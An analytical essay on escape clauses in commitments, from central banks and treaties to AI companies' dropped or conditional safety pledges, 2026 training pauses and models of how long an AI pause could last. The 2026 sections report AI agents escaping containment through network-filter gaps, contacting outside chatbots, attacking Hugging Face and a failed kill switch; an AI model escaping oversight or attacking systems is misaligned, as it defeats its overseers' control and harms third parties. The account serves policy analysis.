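A rule with no exceptions can do harm in an emergency, but making exceptions easy leaves the rule with little effect. One solution is an escape clause, which lets people set aside a commitment in stated circumstances or by accepting a stated penalty. AI companies' safety policies have included such clauses.

In a hypothetical example, a government gains 3 by setting a rule aside in an ordinary year and 20 in an emergency. Each time, the country later loses 10 because people trust the rule less. An exception leaves the country 7 worse off in an ordinary year and 10 better off in an emergency. The government ignores the later loss and compares its gain with the penalty it would face for overriding the rule, such as a public row or a lost vote. The last column compares each result, over nine ordinary years and one emergency, with a rule that nobody ever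 breaks. It leaves out the penalty, which the politicians bear.

| Price of overriding the rule | Ordinary years | Emergency | Effect on the country over ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Government breaks the rule | Government breaks the rule | −53 |
| 8 | Government keeps the rule | Government breaks the rule | +10 |
| 50 | Government keeps the rule | Government keeps the rule | 0 |

Any price between 3 and 20 gives the best result. The government will pay it only in an emergency, so nobody has to prove that there is one. A price of 2 never stops anybody, which was roughly the situation when Congress could call a census an emergency.

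A penalty of 50 for making an exception is worse than it looks, because a government can also repeal the rule. If the penalty for repeal is 15, the government will repeal the rule in the first emergency to gain 20. If that happens in the fifth year, the country gains 10 that year but loses 7 in each of the five ordinary years that follow, a net loss of 25. Making exceptions harder without making repeal harder can therefore weaken a rule, because the government will choose whichever has the smaller penalty.

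Susanne Lohmann worked out the theory for central banks in 1992. In her model, the government appoints a strict central banker and can overrule the bank, but loses something by doing so. The banker ignores the government in ordinary times, but in a severe enough shock gives it just enough of what it wants to avoid being overruled. The government therefore never uses its power, although the power affects what the bank does in every crisis. Canada has a similar arrangement. Since 1967 the finance minister has been able to give the Bank of Canada a binding order on monetary policy, but only in writing and in public, and no minister has ever done so.

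The right penalty for breaking a rule depends on how strong the temptation is. *Public debt rule breaking by time-inconsistent voters* (Arawatari and Ono, 2020) models voters who can break a debt limit at an extra cost. In the model, countries with a strong present bias break it anyway. Like the savers who chose small penalties, the voters who most need a rule are the most likely to find it too weak. The penalty can also shrink each time people break the rule, as seems to have happened in Chile, where the third withdrawal came nine months after the first.

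Sometimes nobody can set a price for breaking a commitment, perhaps because no court would enforce a fine, and nobody can check whether an emergency is real. Manuel Amador, Iván Werning and George-Marios Angeletos studied this problem in 2006 for a person who wants to save, is tempted to spend, and sometimes has a good reason to spend that only he can see. They found that, under fairly general conditions, the best rule requires him to save a minimum amount each month and lets him decide whether to save more. This limits the worst lapses and leaves him a choice in all but the most expensive months. The public equivalent is a ceiling on the yearly catch of a fish, which stops boats from taking too many but lets them take fewer in a poor season. John sees the stronger results of the account with fixed payments as consistent with this theory, though the defaults in her experiment show that many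 people cannot keep up fixed payments.

### Treaties as self-binding

A government can also give other countries the power to hold it to a commitment. Harstad and Kessler (2024), in *Present Bias in Politics and Self–Committing Treaties*, argue that countries join some environmental treaties mainly to bind their own later governments. Each government in their model wants its successors to protect the environment but puts its own priorities first while in office, like the borrowing governments that Alesina and Tabellini describe. It therefore behaves as if it were present-biased, with a β below 1.

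A domestic law does little to solve this, because a new government that breaks its predecessor's plan can announce a fresh start and excuse itself from any penalty. Under a treaty, it would have to persuade the other members to excuse it.

Without present bias, the model has the gloomy result that at most three countries will join an ambitious treaty, because each would rather let the others do the work. With it, the largest group that will join is

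m = 2 + √(1 + (1 − β²)/s²)

rounded down, where s is the harm that a country's pollution does to each other member, as a share of the harm it does at home. If β is 0.8 and s is one tenth, eight countries will join. They must also want to stay. The table uses the values from Harstad and Kessler's own illustration: s is one tenth, each period counts for 0.9 of the one before, and there is an even chance that the others will give up if one member cheats.

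| β | Most countries that would join | Most that would keep complying |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (no bias) | 3 | No treaty lasts |
| 0.8 | 8 | 13 |
| 0.5 | 10 | 18 |
| 0.2 | 11 | 7 |
| 0.1 | 12 | No treaty lasts |

A moderate bias toward the present makes treaties larger and more durable. Governments with a very strong bias sign eagerly but then break the treaty, because they hardly care about a punishment that comes later.

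Self-binding helps most when the damage is local. Carbon dioxide harms every country about equally wherever it is emitted, so s is 1 and the limit stays at three countries however strong the bias. A country that protects a wetland, by contrast, gets most of the benefit itself. The Ramsar Convention on wetlands came into force with 23 countries in 1975 and now has 172, although a new member's signature does not oblige the others to do more. The theory could explain this growth, but so could a wish for prestige or for help with conservation. Harstad and Kessler assume that the treaty takes effect only after the government that signed it has had its turn, and fewer countries would sign if the sacrifice began at once.

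### The Antarctic mining ban

In 1991, the 26 countries with a vote in Antarctic affairs agreed to ban mining there. They had negotiated a treaty in 1988 to regulate mining instead, but Australia and France refused to ratify it. The ban is part of an environmental protocol signed in Madrid and took effect in January 1998. It forbids all mineral-related activity except scientific research.

The ban on mining in Antarctica has no end date, although news reports often say it expires in 2048. Before then, the countries with a vote (29 of them in 2025) can lift it only if they all agree. From January 2048, any one of them can call a conference to review it. The conference could adopt a change by a majority that included three-quarters of the 26 original voting countries. The change would take effect only if three-quarters of the current voting countries ratified it, including all 26 original ones,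 and a binding system for regulating mining was already in force. At the insistence of the United States, any country can leave the protocol on two years' notice if a change adopted by the conference has not come into force within three years.

These rules are close to the price of 50 in the example, and exit is slow and visible, which should make an angry repeal less likely. No country has mined in Antarctica since the ban. But the ban has been easy to keep so far, because most of the rock lies under thick ice and companies can get the same minerals far more cheaply elsewhere. Governments give up very little by obeying it, and it will face a serious test only if mining there becomes profitable.

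### The whaling moratorium

Commercial whaling was still an active industry in 1982, when the International Whaling Commission voted to set all commercial catch limits at zero from the 1985–86 season. Hunters had driven one species after another close to extinction. The Commission promised a full scientific assessment by 1990, after which it would consider other limits. Changing the limits requires a three-quarters majority.

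The Commission's scientists devised a cautious formula for calculating safe catches. When the Commission declined to adopt it in 1993, the chairman of the scientific committee, Philip Hammond, resigned. The Commission accepted the formula the next year but has never used it to set commercial catch limits, because members could not agree on a system of inspection. By then many governments opposed killing whales no matter how plentiful they were. The moratorium is still in force, more than 35 years after the review was due.

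Countries that wanted to hunt whales have used exemptions from the International Whaling Commission's ban on commercial whaling or left the Commission. Norway had lodged a formal objection, which exempted it from the ban, and it resumed commercial whaling in 1993. Iceland left the Commission in 1992 and rejoined ten years later with a reservation that allowed it to hunt. Japan hunted for decades under an exemption for research. The International Court of Justice ruled in 2014 that Japan's Antarctic programme did not qualify. Japan left the Commission in 2019 and now hunts commercially in its own waters. In recent years the three countries together have usually killed fewer than 1,000 whales a year, compared with well over 10,000 in the early 1980s.

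The exits probably helped the moratorium survive, because the few countries that cared most about whaling could go their own way without persuading the rest to lift the ban. Demand for whale meat was also falling. As a temporary measure, though, the moratorium failed. Canada's government reopened the cod fishery after its scientists lowered the threshold for recovery. The whaling nations had the opposite experience, because the majority's aim changed from rebuilding the stocks to ending the hunt. The 1982 decision required the Commission to consider new catch limits but did not require it to set any, whatever its scientists found. A government asked to accept a temporary halt to another industry has reason to ask who will decide when the halt ends, and what happens if they refuse to end it.

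## What happened to AI companies' promises to pause

Unlike the whaling moratorium, which began on a fixed date, AI companies' promises to hold back mostly take effect only if a danger appears. In an if-then commitment, a company promises to take a stated safety measure, or to stop, if an AI model reaches a stated capability. For instance, it might promise to add filters before releasing a model that could help a science graduate make a biological weapon, so that the model's users can't get that help. It might also promise to guard the model's weights, the numbers a model learns in training, because anyone who stole them could run the model without the filters. If these safeguards weren't ready in time, the company would pause.

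A company gives up almost nothing by promising to pause while the danger is distant, so people who disagree about how soon it will arrive can still agree on what to do when it does. But the company has to keep the promise when its models are most valuable and the safeguards are most expensive. It may then find that its reasons for making the promise don't give it a reason to keep it, like a government that vowed never to pay ransoms and now faces a kidnapping. The company also usually sets the threshold for pausing, runs the tests and interprets the results itself.

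### Anthropic's policy from 2023 to 2026

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published the first policy of this kind, the Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. It sorted models into AI Safety Levels, each with its own required safeguards. Level 2 covered existing chatbots, and Level 3 required stronger defences against misuse and theft. Anthropic left Level 4 and above largely undefined, intending to define them later. It promised to pause development and deployment if its models were about to reach a level before the safeguards were ready.

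*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund for the research organisation GovAI, describes how Anthropic greatly widened an escape clause in a footnote to its policy. In 2023 the company allowed itself to loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as a bad actor developing AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent, and only if AI could help prevent it. Version 2.0, in October 2024, let Anthropic lower its safeguards if another developer had passed one of Anthropic's thresholds, or was about to, without equivalent protection. Anthropic would then put significant effort into persuading the US government to regulate.

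At first, only the threat of catastrophe could have justified an exception to the promise to pause. After October 2024, a careless competitor could justify one, and such competitors are not rare. The promise therefore already depended on what other companies did, although few people outside the field would have known this.

In May 2025 Anthropic put the Level 3 safeguards in place for the first time because it could no longer rule out that its newest model had passed the threshold for chemical and biological weapons, though it was not sure that it had. Earlier that month, however, it had narrowed the Level 3 security standard. According to the version list in Anthropic (2026), version 2.2 no longer required this security to stop sophisticated insiders. Before then, the standard had exempted only highly sophisticated insiders working under the influence of a foreign state. Anthropic called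 this a minor revision, and it may have been, but the timing was similar to that of Canada's lowered limit for cod.

Another threshold, for AI research, was the ability to fully automate the work of an entry-level remote researcher at Anthropic. If a model crossed it, the company would have to write an "affirmative case" setting out the main risks from a model that pursued the wrong goals and explaining how it had reduced them. On 10 February 2026, Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold. It admitted that ruling out a crossing was becoming harder and required more subjective judgement than it would like, and it removed the threshold two weeks later.

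Version 3.0 of Anthropic's safety policy, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped the promise to pause. Anthropic turned its most demanding safeguards, such as security strong enough to stop foreign governments from stealing a model, into recommendations for the whole industry. It would promote them but would not commit to following them alone. It still promised to keep the Level 3 protections and publish a Risk Report every three to six months, whatever its rivals did. It would also publish a roadmap of safety goals, which it said were not hard commitments.

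Anthropic changed the starting point for its future safeguards, though it did not weaken any already in place. Williams and Freund explain that under the old policy, the company started from strong safeguards and could relax them if rivals were lax. It now starts from weaker safeguards and will strengthen them if rivals do the same or if it has a clear lead.

Anthropic made three smaller revisions by the end of May, none of which restored the promise. Version 3.1 made explicit that the company can still pause whenever it thinks this appropriate, as any company can. Version 3.2 gave the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to hold Anthropic to its public mission, the power to request outside reviews of Risk Reports and to approve the reviewers. Version 3.3 revised the threshold for new kinds of chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, also lists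 an updated threshold for the automation of AI research.

Anthropic has met at least one of its non-binding goals early. Its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) describes a plan to build a system that finds weaknesses in its weapons filters as well as everyone in its bug bounty programme combined. The programme pays outsiders to find such weaknesses. Anthropic set a target date of January 2027 and finished in October 2026.

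### Anthropic's reasons for dropping the promise

Anthropic (2026) gave its vague thresholds as one reason for the rewrite. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue convincingly that the risk was low, but the tests could not show that the risk was high either. It supported a long laboratory trial to find out more, but the results were still ambiguous. By the time such a trial ends, more powerful models are available.

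Governments had also done less than Anthropic hoped. The company had expected that when models reached the higher thresholds, the world would see the danger and governments would help with safeguards that no company could provide alone. Instead, politicians had turned to competitiveness and growth. The safeguards still looked as difficult as before. RAND, an American research organisation, had judged that security able to withstand the most capable intelligence agencies was "currently not possible" and would probably need government help.

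These difficulties are real, but they don't explain why Anthropic should continue without the safeguards. The promise to pause was written for cases where the safeguards aren't ready. If Anthropic can't build them alone, a pause is more likely to be necessary. Vague tests are a reason to improve the tests or act on weaker evidence, as Anthropic did in May 2025.

Anthropic dropped its promise to pause because of a forecast about its rivals. In its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026), the company argues that if one developer paused while others carried on, those with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the developer that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic concedes in the same passage that this situation "has not yet arisen".

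Anthropic writes that when it drafted the original policy, it recognised that a single company would probably find the strictest safeguards difficult or impossible to achieve. It made the promise anyway, hoping governments would step in before it had to keep the promise, and it kept the power to rewrite the policy if they did not.

### Whether Anthropic broke its word

Critics accused Anthropic of breaking a promise when it rewrote its policy. Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, describes its biggest change as a move away from "implied" commitments to pause, while others argue that the commitments were stronger than that. The old text supports the critics. Anthropic had called its policy a public commitment not to train or deploy models that could cause a catastrophe unless it had adequate safeguards. Keeping that commitment would mean pausing if the safeguards were inadequate, whether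 or not the policy used the word "pause".

In Anthropic's defence, the policy had always included an escape clause, and the company had always said it would revise the text. Anthropic also says it made the change before its models reached the levels at which it might have had to pause. If so, it withdrew the promise before it applied, which is less serious than refusing to pause once it did. But Williams and Freund point out that many people took the promise to be binding and that Anthropic did not correct them. It benefited from their trust for more than two years.

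Williams and Freund disliked the change at first. They thought a real pause by a leading company would have been a credible signal of danger and might have spurred governments to act. A Risk Report that called the danger unacceptable but justified releasing the model anyway would not have the same effect. They also feared that other companies, many of which had modelled their policies on Anthropic's, would now weaken their own.

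They ended up more positive. As they saw it, Anthropic could keep the promise and fall behind, keep it and use the escape clause when the time came, or drop it openly and publish more about its risks. They preferred the third option. They had never thought Anthropic was likely to pause, so they did not believe the world was losing much. They also wanted the company to campaign harder for regulation, since its own argument implied that only regulation could solve the problem. In November 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published detailed proposals for legislation.

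Anthropic was also reportedly concerned that its old policy gave it an incentive not to declare a threshold crossed, because doing so could require very expensive safeguards or even a pause. Suppose a company that fails to declare a dangerous model would lose 40 through accidents, lawsuits and damage to its reputation. If the required safeguards cost 10, the company should declare once it thinks the model is 25% likely to be dangerous. If they cost 30, it will wait until it is 75% sure. If declaring means a pause that costs 50, it will never declare, even when it is certain. A strict promise can therefore leave the public knowing less about a model's danger than a mild one would.

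Anthropic's behaviour fits this pattern. It adopted the Level 3 safeguards, which it could manage, while still unsure that it needed them, but in another uncertain case it decided that Opus 4.6 fell short of the research threshold. An honest assessor might have reached the same conclusions, though, and Anthropic published a report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6 even though its policy did not require one. Doubts about its assessments continued after it dropped its promise to pause. In November 2026 METR, the nonprofit evaluator, found that Anthropic's August report had understated how much the company's AI development had sped up.

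In a securities filing of 10 November, shortly before it sold shares to the public, Anthropic announced that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated research, based on what it expected of future models. This was the closest thing yet to a test of what the rewrite changed. Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026), which summarises a Financial Times report, describes the announcement as activating part of the policy.

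In 2025, Anthropic's policy required the company to protect any model that could dramatically accelerate AI progress from theft by foreign governments, and to pause if it lacked that protection. Under version 3.1, if a model crosses the comparable threshold, Anthropic commits to do ambitious security research, keep detailed logs of its own AI development, systematically test its models' behaviour and get an outside review, but it doesn't commit to pause. The comparison is rough because Anthropic revised the definition of the threshold between the two versions.

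### Promises at OpenAI and Google DeepMind

Anthropic's main rivals also made their commitments conditional. In the April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI said that it might adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It said it would first confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment publicly and determine that the adjustment would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It also promised to remain more protective than the other developer. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework of February 2025 was less specific. The company said that its adoption of the framework's measures might depend on whether others in the field adopted similar ones.

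OpenAI's clause is the hardest to use quietly because it requires a public announcement. Anthropic's version 2 clause required the company to lobby for regulation, while Google DeepMind's had no such condition. Together, the clauses create a stag hunt, in which one careless developer could allow the rest to relax their own commitments.

OpenAI also made a promise that didn't depend on anybody else. In July 2023 it announced a team to work on controlling AI systems much smarter than people, led by Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike. It pledged to devote 20% of the computing power it had secured by then to this work over four years. Both leaders left in May 2024, and OpenAI disbanded the team. Leike wrote that his team had sometimes struggled to get computing power. Fortune interviewed about half a dozen people and reported that OpenAI had repeatedly turned down the team's requests and that the team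 never received close to 20%.

OpenAI's pledge did not specify how much of the computing power it would provide each year, so the company could argue that it had until July 2027 to deliver. But the amount was fixed in 2023, and OpenAI's total computing power has grown enormously since, so keeping the promise would have taken a smaller share of it each year. No rival's move or new discovery is known to have made the work less worthwhile. Most likely, other teams wanted the same chips for products that would make money sooner, although the evidence for this comes mostly from people who had left the company or were unhappy there.

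A systematic count is a better guide than single cases like these. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), by Jennifer Wang and colleagues, is the best available. It scored 16 companies on eight promises they had made to the US government in 2023. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and the average was just over half. The average for protecting model weights was 17%, and 11 companies scored zero on it.

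Wang and colleagues could score only what companies had disclosed, so a firm with excellent but secret security would score badly. None of the eight promises was to pause. The scores suggest that companies keep promises more reliably when they give up little by doing so and outsiders can see it, but the scores can't show whether any company would stop work if it had much to lose.

### Pauses and delays in 2026

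Anthropic and OpenAI both held back several times during 2026. Each time, the company set the conditions itself and kept control over the decision to resume.

| Restraint | Trigger | Length | Known cost | Condition for ending it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic limits access to Mythos, April | The model's skill at finding and exploiting software flaws | No date set | Lost sales, amount not disclosed | Better safeguards against misuse |
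| OpenAI pauses some training, August | A cyberattack by its own AI, and a possible "Critical" cyber rating for its Astra model | About two weeks | Not disclosed | Stronger monitoring, alignment and security |
| OpenAI pauses frontier training, September | An agent's escape through a gap in network filters | 20 September to 1 October | One training run abandoned | Confidence in "additional safeguards" |
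| Anthropic delays training its next model, November | No incident, according to Anthropic | At least six weeks, to January | Part of six weeks' progress | Satisfaction with progress on safety and security |

Anthropic restricted sales of Claude Mythos Preview but not development. In the spring, it gave the model only to selected organisations, including some that maintain widely used software, so that they could fix flaws before attackers found them. Its own policy contained no commitment to do this, as Anthropic had removed references to cyber operations in February.

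Anthropic went on training more capable models, and some of them escaped during cybersecurity tests. The Beijing business newspaper 北京商报 reported in *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026) that the company reviewed more than 141,000 test runs and disclosed three escapes. An outside testing partner had misconfigured its network, which let models including Mythos 5 reach real servers on the internet. Anthropic then moved about 150 product engineers to safety and reliability work and suspended inessential training.

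Rojas (2026) reports in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* that by December, Anthropic's newest publicly available models included Mythos 5.2. Johnson (2026) reports in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* that Amodei had also held back the general release of some new models until the company improved its classifiers, the programs that detect attempts at misuse.

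OpenAI's August pause is probably the closest any company has come to stopping because of an if-then commitment. According to Constantin's *OpenAI slows Astra over critical cyber risk* (2026), the company announced on 7 August that it could not rule out critical cyber capabilities in a forthcoming model called Astra, and slowed its work on the model. "Critical" is the highest rating in OpenAI's framework and calls for safeguards even during a model's development. On 18 August OpenAI announced further measures in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, citing both Astra and a July incident in which its AI had attacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share models.

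Axios described the August measure as a two-week pause in some reinforcement learning, the part of training in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for success. Heath (2026) adds in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* that OpenAI shifted resources towards safety. By 11 September, only five weeks after OpenAI first raised the alarm about Astra, the model was available to the public. Siddiqui (2026) reports in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* that Astra was so popular that OpenAI had stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 plan.

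The next pause followed an escape on 20 September. An agent assigned to look up information found a gap in the filters on its network access and contacted a public chatbot through it. According to 北京商报, OpenAI's monitoring system raised an alarm within 15 minutes, and human reviewers received it three minutes later. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports that OpenAI's kill switch failed.

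OpenAI announced on 25 September that it had paused training and evaluation of its latest models, while ChatGPT kept running. The company promised to resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards" (Condon, 2026, *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*). It also decided never to restart the training run in which the escape happened. The pause may have cost OpenAI less than it seems, because the company was short of computing power for its customers and might have been able to use some of the idle training chips to serve them.

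Training resumed on 1 October. Three weeks later, OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* described how the company had moved the work into an offline environment and used its strongest models to search for ways out. The tests found several, including new routes to the internet and ways for supposedly isolated tasks to communicate. This suggests that OpenAI used the pause and the weeks after it for serious work. But outsiders cannot check whether a company is "confident", and OpenAI published the detailed description too late to influence the decision to resume.

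Anthropic's latest delay moved pretraining, the first stage of training, for its next model from November to January. Its chief executive revealed the delay in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published on 30 November. He wanted more time to protect the model's weights and improve its alignment, meaning how reliably it acts as its developers intend. Anthropic will wait longer if it is not satisfied with its progress by January, but it has not published the standard it will apply.

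Amodei called a six-week delay "very substantial", because American developers are rarely more than a few months ahead of one another. In a footnote that Rojas quotes, he wrote that smaller research projects had continued and would make up for "some (but far from all)" of the delay. Anthropic's current models stayed on sale, though some news reports described the announcement as a pause in releasing a model.

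Sceptics suspected that the delay was mostly for show. A commenter on the LessWrong post *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) asked whether Anthropic had simply reached a natural gap between training runs and would use its chips for later stages of training. Amodei's statement alone can't rule this out. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports better evidence of a real sacrifice: Anthropic was moving more than 100 technical employees, including senior leaders, from building models to safety and security. METR's staff, who have employee-like access to the company, may be able to check both claims.

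### Testing the five explanations

Anthropic plainly dropped its promise to pause, and the best explanation is that it feared rivals would press ahead. None of the actual pauses is a clear case of abandonment, since OpenAI resumed when it judged its safeguards good enough and Anthropic's delay has not ended.

If competition stops a company from holding back, the company should be willing to do more when its rivals are bound too. Anthropic's plans fit this prediction, which adds to the evidence from its own statements about its motives. Version 3.1 includes commitments that apply only if Anthropic can be confident that other developers are following its recommendations. In the November essay, Amodei calls for a law that would make every leading developer wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much more powerful model to help build the next one. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls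 for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that he chose a trial period of 14 days for Anthropic alone.

Still, a company can call for a rule that it doesn't expect to pass, and nobody has seen what Anthropic would do if its rivals verifiably stopped. It is also unclear whether fear of being overtaken has kept pauses short. All the halts in training so far have been shorter than the few months that usually separate the leading American companies, which is consistent with that fear, but OpenAI may have resumed after 11 days simply because its engineers had fixed the problem.

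Shifting incentives may also have played a part. Anthropic wanted its promise to influence others, and to a large extent it did. Eleven other companies adopted similar frameworks, and lawmakers in California, New York and the European Union drew on them. By then Anthropic had much of the influence it wanted and was left mostly with the obligation to pause. This resembles the problem that Kydland and Prescott described. However, there is no sign that anyone at Anthropic reasoned this way, and the company publicly complained that the promise had influenced governments too little.

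Anthropic had also hoped to discipline itself with the policy, which made safeguards a requirement for launching new models. It says this worked for the Level 3 protections, which were within its means. But the policy was a weak commitment to a damaging pause, because Anthropic could rewrite it, just as the US Congress could rewrite the deficit limits it had set for itself.

The facts changed only in part. RAND published its warning about security in 2024, well before Anthropic's decision, and Williams and Freund, who had no stake in Anthropic's sales, largely accepted its reasoning. Both points are evidence that Anthropic genuinely changed its mind. But Williams and Freund accepted only that a lone pause might achieve little while rivals carried on, not that the danger had shrunk. In November Anthropic required a higher standard of safety for its next model than it had met so far, which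 suggests that the company thinks caution has become more valuable.

There is little evidence that investors made the companies abandon their promises by judging them too early. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day it announced the delay, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026). But one day's trading, less than two weeks after the shares were first listed, can't show how investors would react to a year-long delay. It also isn't evidence about the private investors who owned part of the company in February.

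Lobbying by organised groups that bear the costs of caution explains the least here. A fishing fleet has to lobby a minister to end a closure, but a company that bears the cost of its own promise can change the terms itself. By the autumn of 2026, organised groups were pressing for more caution. Nolan describes resignations by safety researchers, a coalition's statement that Anthropic was not a safe AI company, and more than 100 protesters outside its headquarters on the day its shares began trading. Johnson reports a broad voter backlash against AI in the midterm elections, and the incoming Democratic majority in the House of Representatives had promised to regulate the industry. Because holding back was unusually popular at the time, the pauses of August to November are a poor guide to what the same companies would do if it were not.

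## How long a slowdown or pause in AI could last

AI companies' voluntary training pauses in 2026 ranged from eleven days to a planned six weeks. Most pauses proposed for the whole field would last longer, and many would cover companies or countries that have not volunteered.

The best-known proposal for a pause is an open letter published in March 2023 by the Future of Life Institute, a charity concerned with dangerous technologies. It called on every AI laboratory to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months. The laboratories were to use the time to agree on shared safety rules, and governments were to impose a moratorium if the laboratories refused to pause. More than 30,000 people signed, but no leading company paused and no government imposed a moratorium. The letter set a minimum length for the pause but included no test of when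 the new rules would be good enough.

### What the proposals of 2026 ask for

In July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published a more modest request called "Pacing the Frontier". The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz reproduces the text in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier* and counts 1,224 signatures. The signatories ask the US government to back international work on the technology and institutions that an industry-wide slowdown would require, but they leave open whether and when one should happen. Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the statement. By one rough count, about 10% of Anthropic's staff signed, 3% of OpenAI's and 2% of Google DeepMind's, while SpaceX's AI division was absent.

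Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, went further in September, calling in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) for companies to improve their models more slowly so that work on preventing harm could keep up. He proposed placing evaluators with employee-like access inside each company, having industry and democratic governments jointly control the pace, and coordinating with China while keeping controls on chip exports. In November he outlined a law based on these ideas, with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI that improves AI, and pacing of the frontier. He still considers a full pause infeasible and undesirable.

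The speed limit is a wait of 60 to 90 days before a much more powerful model may help build the next one. Anthropic is trying out a 14-day wait. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) compares the company to a driver in thick fog near the Grand Canyon who slows from 90 km/h to 85. He supposes that six more generations of models would follow once AI begins to improve itself rapidly. Six waits of 14 days add up to 12 weeks, and six waits of 60 to 90 days add up to 12 to 18 months. The actual delay would be shorter, because older models could continue the research in the meantime.

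In a September letter on the New York State Assembly (2026) website, the sponsors of three state AI safety laws asked the companies to set up an agreed pacing framework immediately, before Congress acts. They wanted it to last until progress on safety had "demonstrably surpassed" the race for capability.

Plan A is the most detailed of the long proposals. It comes from the AI Futures Project, a research group headed by former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, and is written as a story about the years to 2040. In it, the United States and China agree in 2029 not to race, pause in 2035 when AI matches the best human experts, and resume development in 2040. *Introducing Plan A* describes a scenario in which America makes only good choices while every other country behaves naturally. Kokotajlo presents it as a minimum standard for judging other plans.

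*A short summary of AI 2040 Plan A* rejects a permanent pause because any permanent agreement would probably break down eventually, leaving the world back where it started. It instead favors a treaty that slows the race but still advances research on aligning and controlling AI. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes a stricter treaty. A coalition led by the United States and China would halt dangerous advances, with no set end date, until development can continue without the risk of catastrophe, though people could keep using today's AI.

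| Proposal | Who would have to comply | How long | What would end it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open letter, March 2023 | Every AI laboratory | At least six months | New safety rules, with no test of whether they suffice |
| "Pacing the Frontier", July 2026 | Nobody yet | No length | Not applicable |
| Amodei, September 2026 | Leading developers, with China to follow by negotiation | Open | Safety work catching up |
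| State lawmakers, September 2026 | Leading developers, by mutual agreement | Open | Safety progress overtaking capability |
| Amodei's speed limit, November 2026 | Leading American developers, by law | 60 to 90 days per model | The wait runs out |
| Plan A | The United States and China | Five years, from 2035 | A planned restart in 2040 |
| Draft treaty, 2025 | A coalition led by the United States and China | Open | Development becoming safe |

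Only the speed limit and Plan A would end on a known date. The other slowdowns would last until somebody decides that AI is safe enough, and the whaling moratorium shows how long such a decision can take when the parties no longer share a goal.

### Why an agreed pause gets harder to keep

The economist Li Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, asks how long two rival countries would keep a pause that both had chosen. In his main example, the pause would last less than two years, because the number of AI chips keeps growing while development stands still.

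He begins with a leader that stops alone while a follower six months behind carries on. A simple estimate would give the leader six months before the follower draws level. But a follower advances partly through its own research and partly by learning from the leader, and there is less to learn as the gap closes. If learning from the leader contributes u times as much as the follower's own research at the start, and that research runs at a constant speed, then

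catch-up time = lead × (1 + u) × ln(1 + u) / u

When u is 3.9, the lead doubles from 6 to 12 months. Gan inferred u rather than measuring it, working backwards from the AI Futures Project's figure of 12 months to find how much the follower must be learning from the leader. In his full model, where research also speeds up, this learning accounts for 81% of the follower's initial progress.

If both countries stop, the gap between them stays the same, but Gan assumes that each country's computing power doubles every six months. Research speed rises with the square root of computing power, so it doubles every year. A follower that starts cheating two years into the pause would have far more chips than one that cheated on the first day. It could catch up in 5.74 months instead of 12, leaving the leader less time to notice and respond.

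Whether a country gains from cheating depends on the chance of detection. In Gan's example, a country gets 2.5 if both comply, 3.2 if it cheats successfully and 1 if both race. If inspectors catch a cheat in time, the other country resumes racing too and both get 1. Cheating therefore gains a country 0.7 if it succeeds and loses it 1.5 if it fails, so the expected gain falls to zero when the chance of detection reaches 0.7/2.2, or about 32%.

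If inspectors would detect an average of m violations a month, they detect a cheat within w months with probability 1 − e^(−mw). For that probability to reach 32%, m × w must be at least 0.383, so halving the time available doubles the monitoring needed. Monitoring costs each country 27 × m, but each gains only 1.5 from the agreement, so neither will pay for an m above 0.0556. At that level, inspectors need 0.383/0.0556 = 6.89 months. If a cheat can catch up sooner, enough monitoring costs more than the agreement is worth.

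| Months into the pause | Months a cheat needs to catch up | Cost of enough monitoring | Gain left for each country |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.00 | 0.86 | 0.64 |
| 6 | 10.25 | 1.01 | 0.49 |
| 12 | 8.61 | 1.20 | 0.30 |
| 18 | 7.10 | 1.46 | 0.04 |
| 24 | 5.74 | 1.80 | −0.30 |

The gain runs out at month 18.9. It runs out at month 10.9 if the leader would need two months to restart its programme after a warning, or if computing power doubles every three months instead of six.

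Better terms or cheaper monitoring would make the agreement last longer. Gan considers having the follower promise to match the leader's safety research, with inspectors checking that it does. This makes the pause safer and so more valuable to both countries, and they can keep it up until month 25.5. If monitoring costs half as much, the agreement lasts until at least month 31.8. By then a planned three-year pause is so near its end that a country that cheated could not catch up before everyone restarted. If monitoring costs twice as much, the countries never agree to pause.

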